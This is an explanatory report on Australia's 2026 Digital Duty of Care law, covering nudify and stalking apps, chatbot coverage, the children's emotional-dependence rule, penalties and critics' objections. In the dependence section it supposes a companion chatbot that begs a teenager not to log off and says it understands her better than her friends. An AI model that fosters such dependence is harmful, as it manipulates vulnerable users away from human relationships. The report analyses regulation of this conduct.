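Under section 86B, eSafety could order a search engine or an app store to remove advertisements for a nudify app. The section does not apply to social networks, so eSafety could not use it to order Meta to remove an advertisement from Facebook or Instagram. Rickard's review also recommended powers to disrupt the business of services that break the law. In April 2026 the government deferred those powers for further consideration, partly because of their possible effects on legitimate companies such as advertisers. eSafety therefore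 largely cannot use section 86B to cut off the services' income, as Inman Grant wants to do.

The draft adds another remedy for people depicted in fake nudes. If an image remains available after eSafety has issued a removal notice, eSafety could order a search engine to stop linking to it. eSafety says it already gets material removed in up to 98% of image-based abuse cases. The new order would be most useful in the remaining cases, particularly where the site hosting the image ignores the regulator.

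### The promise on stalking apps

Wells had made the same promise about undetectable stalking tools, but by April 2026 the government was treating them differently from nudify apps. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) supported Rickard's recommendation on both kinds of app, but promised "new bespoke powers" only for nudify apps and websites. Work on stalking apps would continue through the general duty of care.

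The later documents follow the same division. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* lists new powers to remove nudification apps and websites among the government's proposals, and the September draft has no equivalent for stalking tools. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in November after the House amendments, lists the bill's takedown notices. These deal with fake nude material, cyberbullying, adult cyber-abuse and links, and none is for stalking apps.

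The general duty might still help. It covers app stores, and the draft defines seriously harmful material to include anything that encourages or gives instructions for a crime. An app advertised as a way to spy on a partner could fit that definition, since stalking is a crime. The definition would be harder to apply to an app sold as a family tracker, even one with a setting that hid it from the person being followed.

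The draft's provision on harassment doesn't fit secret tracking very well either. It covers conduct "intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual", but someone who uses an undetectable tracker may want the victim never to notice. The minister could add such tools to the list of serious harms, but app stores would still only have to take "reasonably practicable" steps.

On this evidence, the government kept its specific promise on nudify apps but not on stalking apps. Under the draft's timetable, even the general duty starts about a year after the nudify power. Until then, someone who finds a hidden tracker has to rely mainly on the stalking laws that Wells said were not enough to prevent the abuse.

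## The Digital Duty of Care law and AI chatbots

The 2025 codes list the kinds of material that a chatbot provider must keep from children, and each nudify notice deals with one app or website. A duty of care is broader because it requires the provider to look for the harm its service could foreseeably cause, including harm that no code mentions, and reduce it in advance.

### From the review to the final vote

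The main recommendation of Rickard's review was a single overarching duty, according to White & Case's *Review of the Online Safety Act*. The Office of Impact Analysis notes that Rickard concluded the existing rules had not kept pace with changes online.

The government received her report, with its 67 recommendations, on 31 October 2024 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Michelle Rowland, who was communications minister before Wells, soon told Parliament that the government would legislate a duty of care. But the government did not publish its full response until 14 April 2026, when it agreed to implement or further consider 64 of the recommendations.

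The Australian Government took comments on the draft bill from 8 to 22 September, about half the minimum period that the Act sets for a draft industry code. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October with 23 amendments. The opposition Coalition was against it, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) reported on 24 November that the government and the Greens had agreed after months of negotiation. In return, the Greens won higher penalties and a right for Australians to sue.

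The Senate passed the bill the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the House gave its final agreement by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

The duty starts 12 months after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. Press reports of the vote give no date for assent, but it had probably come by early December. Telecompaper had reported by then that the power against nudify apps was in effect, and in the draft that power starts the day after assent. The duty would therefore start in late November or early December 2027.

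### Which chatbots the duty covers

The Australian Government's September draft lists the services that owe the duty. One entry covers a service that lets people generate material with AI and share it through another listed service, such as a social network. A companion app that has no sharing function and that people use only in private might fall outside that entry.

However, private use is unlikely to be a loophole, because a service only has to fit one entry on the list. A stand-alone companion app would normally count as a designated internet service, as it does under the 2025 codes. A companion inside a messaging app or an online game would come under the entry for that type of service.

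Reports on the final law support this reading. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* names AI chatbot providers among the companies that must protect their users. The law also has a rule on children's emotional dependence on chatbots, and that rule would cover little if one-to-one conversations were exempt.

The draft exempts lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but this wouldn't cover a conversation with a chatbot, because a chatbot isn't an adult. That matters less for sexual role play, because the draft's list of serious harms doesn't include legal sexual material for adults.

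The company that provides the service owes the duty, and so does anyone in a position to control the service day to day. A business that runs a companion app on another developer's model would itself owe the duty.

The minister can exempt services that pose little risk or have minimal use in Australia. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that Wells gave a café's or a bookkeeper's website as examples of low risk. The minimal-use ground could matter more for AI, because it would allow a minister to exempt a risky companion app that few Australians use. The minister would first have to seek and consider eSafety's advice.

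### What a provider has to do

Under the draft, a provider must protect everyone in Australia from "seriously harmful" material and conduct. For a chatbot, the most relevant examples are encouragement of suicide, self-harm, crime or illicit drug use. The provider must also protect children from pornography, abuse, instructions for disordered eating, and anything else that could seriously harm them.

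The draft also protects children from harmful design features. The features it names, such as endless feeds and counts of views or followers, come from social media. A companion chatbot could have none of these and still be hard for a lonely child to stop using.

The draft requires a provider to do what is "reasonably practicable". That means weighing:

- how likely the harm is and how bad it could be
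- what the company knows, or ought to know, about the risk and ways to reduce it
- whether suitable ways to reduce it are available
- the cost and the effect on privacy, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk

Suppose an AI companion company knows that teenagers use its app and that its self-harm filter often fails. A teenager could die, and better filters and age checks exist, so the company would struggle to argue that these measures cost too much. Having staff read every conversation might catch more cases, but the loss of privacy could well be grossly disproportionate.

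The wording changed before the bill passed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes a requirement to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". The Senate committee that examined the bill discussed privacy and cost as matters to take into account, so the bill appears to have kept some of the draft's weighing of factors. The committee also discussed whether the new standard was clear enough. "Appropriate" gives companies less guidance than the draft's list of factors, unless the final law has a similar list.

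The draft also specifically requires a provider to manage its design features appropriately, assess its risks in writing and take effective measures to deal with the risks it finds. Failing to do any one of these breaches the duty, even if no one comes to harm.

The risk assessment must cover all reasonably foreseeable risks, where they come from, who might be harmed, and how likely and severe the harm could be. The provider must also record what it is doing about each risk, how well it expects those measures to work, and why. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before any change that could add a new risk. Giving a companion chatbot a long-term memory or a voice would probably count as such a change, since either could make it feel more like a person.

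The provider must keep each assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request. If a child later came to harm, eSafety could check whether the provider had identified the risk and what it had decided to do about it.

### Chatbots and emotional dependence

The rule on emotional dependence began as an amendment by Kate Chaney, the independent MP. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) gives the wording, from a Guardian report. The rule covers AI chatbot material or conduct that meets all of these conditions:

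- it "simulates emotional intimacy"
- it "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it"
- the dependence is "in place of human relationships"

Emotional intimacy alone does not meet the test, so Stan described the law too broadly when it reported that chatbots would be barred from building such intimacy with children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* says that the rule does not bar children from using chatbots and that the amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct. A provider therefore has to protect children from this behaviour as part of its general duty.

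Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026) describes a campaign to go further by extending the social media minimum age to chatbots. It quotes a young user who said she knew her chatbot "isn't a human" but used it regularly because she believed it could offer some emotional understanding. Her case suggests that reminding children they are talking to a machine would not be enough to prevent dependence.

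The clearest target is the romantic companion chatbot, which is designed to simulate intimacy. One that begged a 15-year-old not to log off, or told her that it understood her better than her friends did, would probably meet the other conditions too. It's less clear whether the rule would apply to an affectionate chatbot that encouraged her to see her friends. The company could avoid most of the problem by keeping children out with an effective age check. The rule does not protect an adult who becomes dependent on the same app.

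A homework tutor would normally fall outside the rule because it doesn't simulate emotional intimacy or replace a student's relationships. This is true even if the student relies on it for every essay, which could be bad for his education. The tutor's status could change if the company designed it to tell him that it had missed him and wanted to be his closest friend.

A mental-health chatbot is the hardest case because it may need to sound warm for a distressed teenager to keep talking, and she may come back every day because it helps. Its legal position would probably depend on whether it directs her towards other people. A chatbot that helped her plan a conversation with a parent or counsellor would be in a much better position than one that offered itself as a substitute. But some children have nobody they trust, and a chatbot could become their main support without discouraging them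 from seeking anyone else. A cautious company might make its chatbot colder or exclude under-18s, and some of those children would lose help they valued.

The new rule applies to chatbots based on how they behave, whereas the 2025 messaging code depends on whether the company designed the chatbot as a companion. The new rule could therefore cover a general assistant that a child treats as a confidant. This closes a gap, since many children use ordinary assistants for personal matters.

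The night before the House vote, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued for action, saying that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend "should be a huge wake up call" for members of Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny. The Guardian linked the government's support for the amendment to his concern.

His argument relies on stories, and calling a chatbot a best friend doesn't show that it has replaced human friends. eSafety's survey measured how many children used companion apps but didn't measure how many depended on them. Although the evidence doesn't show how many children the rule would protect, it can reasonably be defended as a precaution, because a company can stop its chatbot from discouraging friendships with little effect on children who use it for other things.

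### Enforcement and the right to sue

The draft's biggest change to enforcement is that eSafety could seek a penalty for a breach of the duty without first giving a direction, which the codes require.

eSafety can still issue a formal warning or a remedial direction, which requires specific action to prevent future breaches. It might direct a companion company to fix a self-harm filter or introduce age checks. The company can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the direction, but disobeying it attracts the same maximum penalty as breaching the duty.

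The fixed fine that eSafety can issue without going to court also rises tenfold, to 600 penalty units (A$198,000 at the 2025 rate) for each alleged contravention by a company.

The draft's maximum court penalty is 60,000 penalty units, double the figure for the codes. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* put it at A$109.2 million, which implies that a penalty unit had risen from A$330 to A$364:

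60,000 × A$364 × 5 = A$109.2 million

About A$5 million of the increase from A$49.5 million therefore comes from the higher unit value, and the rest from the doubling.

The Greens deal then raised the maximum penalty to 5% of global revenue. ABC News describes this as an increase from A$109 million, while Stan gives the maximum as A$109 million "or up to 5%". If the percentage replaced the fixed amount, a company with revenue of A$20 million would face a maximum of only A$1 million, a cut of more than 99%. The percentage exceeds A$109.2 million only when revenue is above about A$2.2 billion. Stan's version is more plausible, since the deal was meant to increase penalties, and it would leave small AI companion companies facing the fixed maximum.

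Australians will also be able to sue for compensation without waiting for eSafety to act. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, pointed out that the original proposal aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to claim compensation afterwards (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Aashish Srivastava of Monash Business School said the right to sue "could materially strengthen accountability".

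Individuals and groups can sue, and according to Information Age the right extends to harm from AI services. The parents of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm might therefore have a claim. They would presumably have to show that the company breached its duty and that the breach contributed to the harm. The right is unlikely to cover harm that occurred before the duty starts. A separate complaints body is meant to offer a quicker route than court.

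A judgment may have little effect on a small overseas company with no assets in Australia. The draft lets eSafety require a provider to name a contact person who lives in the country, which makes it easier to deliver notices but doesn't guarantee payment.

### Inspecting AI systems

The draft would partly meet Inman Grant's November 2026 call for powers to examine companies' technology. Her staff could open accounts under false identities, talk to a chatbot while posing as a 13-year-old and generate material with AI, as long as producing or possessing it was not a crime. They could check directly whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm or asked a child to keep secrets. Approved university researchers could also use false identities to test services, and the government could make rules giving them access to company data.

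eSafety could also demand internal documents and question people under oath, which should help it learn what a company already knew about its chatbot. The draft does not expressly allow eSafety to run its own tests inside a company's systems. Testing from outside can reveal a failure, but it is less good at showing how often the failure happens across millions of private conversations.

### What happens to the 2025 codes

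The codes stay in force until the duty begins. The draft then repeals the codes, the industry standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Companies whose first reports under the codes are due from March 2027 will therefore have less than a year left under those rules.

| | 2025 codes | Digital Duty of Care |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Listed types of restricted material | All reasonably foreseeable harm |
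| Age checks | Required for high-risk services, with acceptable methods listed | Included in the bill, but not in the September draft |
| Emotional dependence | Not covered | Covered for children |
| What attracts a penalty | Disobeying a direction | Breaching the duty or disobeying a direction |
| Maximum for a company | A$49.5 million at 2025 rates | A$109.2 million or up to 5% of global revenue |
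| Right to sue | No dedicated right | Individuals and groups |

The September draft has no direct replacement for the codes' risk tiers or their list of acceptable age checks. eSafety could set binding requirements for risk assessments and publish guidelines on how to meet the duty. The guidelines are meant to assist companies, and the draft sets no penalty for ignoring them.

The government appears to have added rules on age checks later. The Senate committee's report lists "age assurance and access control measures" among the bill's key provisions. It considers whether they are proportionate, how they would affect privacy and whether they could restrict access to lawful services. These provisions may keep some of the codes' requirements, but perhaps not the same methods or the option of checking ages only for a restricted function.

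A company that already follows the codes has age checks and filters that would also help it meet the duty, but it could no longer assume that following the codes is enough. eSafety will need to publish its guidance well before late 2027 if it wants companies to build the right safeguards in time.

### Objections and replies

The Coalition's main objection is that the law is vague and gives ministers too much power over speech. In *Coalition opposes Labor's Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form*, opposition politicians Henderson, Taylor and Canavan said in September that protecting children could not become an excuse for politicians to control lawful speech. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, later criticised the bill's "undefined concepts of harm", Information Age reported.

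The criticism has some merit for chatbots. The quoted wording of the emotional-dependence rule doesn't specify how much reliance counts as dependence, and an engineer can't easily turn "emotional intimacy" into a test for a model. The draft also lets the minister add new kinds of harm without passing another Act. The minister must seek eSafety's advice but doesn't have to follow it. That power would be useful if chatbots began to harm people in unforeseen ways, but a future minister could use it badly.

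Wells replied, "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks". This is a good argument for placing the duty on companies, but it doesn't define the limits. She also defended the provision on hatred of women by saying it targeted violence and harassment, not opinions about feminism.

Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague harms and large penalties would "push platforms to censor lawful speech" and that the law would disproportionately burden American companies. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* reported that critics described an "Orwellian" system of censorship.

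These warnings are more persuasive for social networks than for the rule on emotional dependence, which restricts how a company's product treats a child. The risk for chatbots is that companies will block too much. A provider worried about a large penalty might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with an adult novelist or giving safety advice to someone who uses drugs. Unlike the September draft, the bill that reached the Senate committee included a category of excluded material. The committee considered how this category applied to harm-reduction and public-interest material. These exclusions should reduce the risk if they are clear.

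eSafety's reply about companies' reliance on engagement may explain why they would resist the law, but it doesn't answer the concern about overblocking.

The civil-liberties group Digital Rights Watch welcomed a duty of care in its *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026), published in April before the draft appeared, because an effective one would move the burden of safety from individuals to corporations. The law firm Mallesons (2026) was more cautious about the draft, warning of a possible chilling effect on expression and practical problems in treating users differently by age.

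Technology companies' practical objections concern cost and uncertainty. The Senate committee considered concerns about the regulatory burden of risk assessments and the effects of the required user controls on service providers. Wells said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, but being small would not be enough to exempt a companion company such as Nomi. She said the 5% penalty lay between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%, and that European courts tended to award only part of the maximum.

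Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. By then the duty should have replaced the codes, so repealing the duty without restoring the codes would leave companion chatbots subject to neither.
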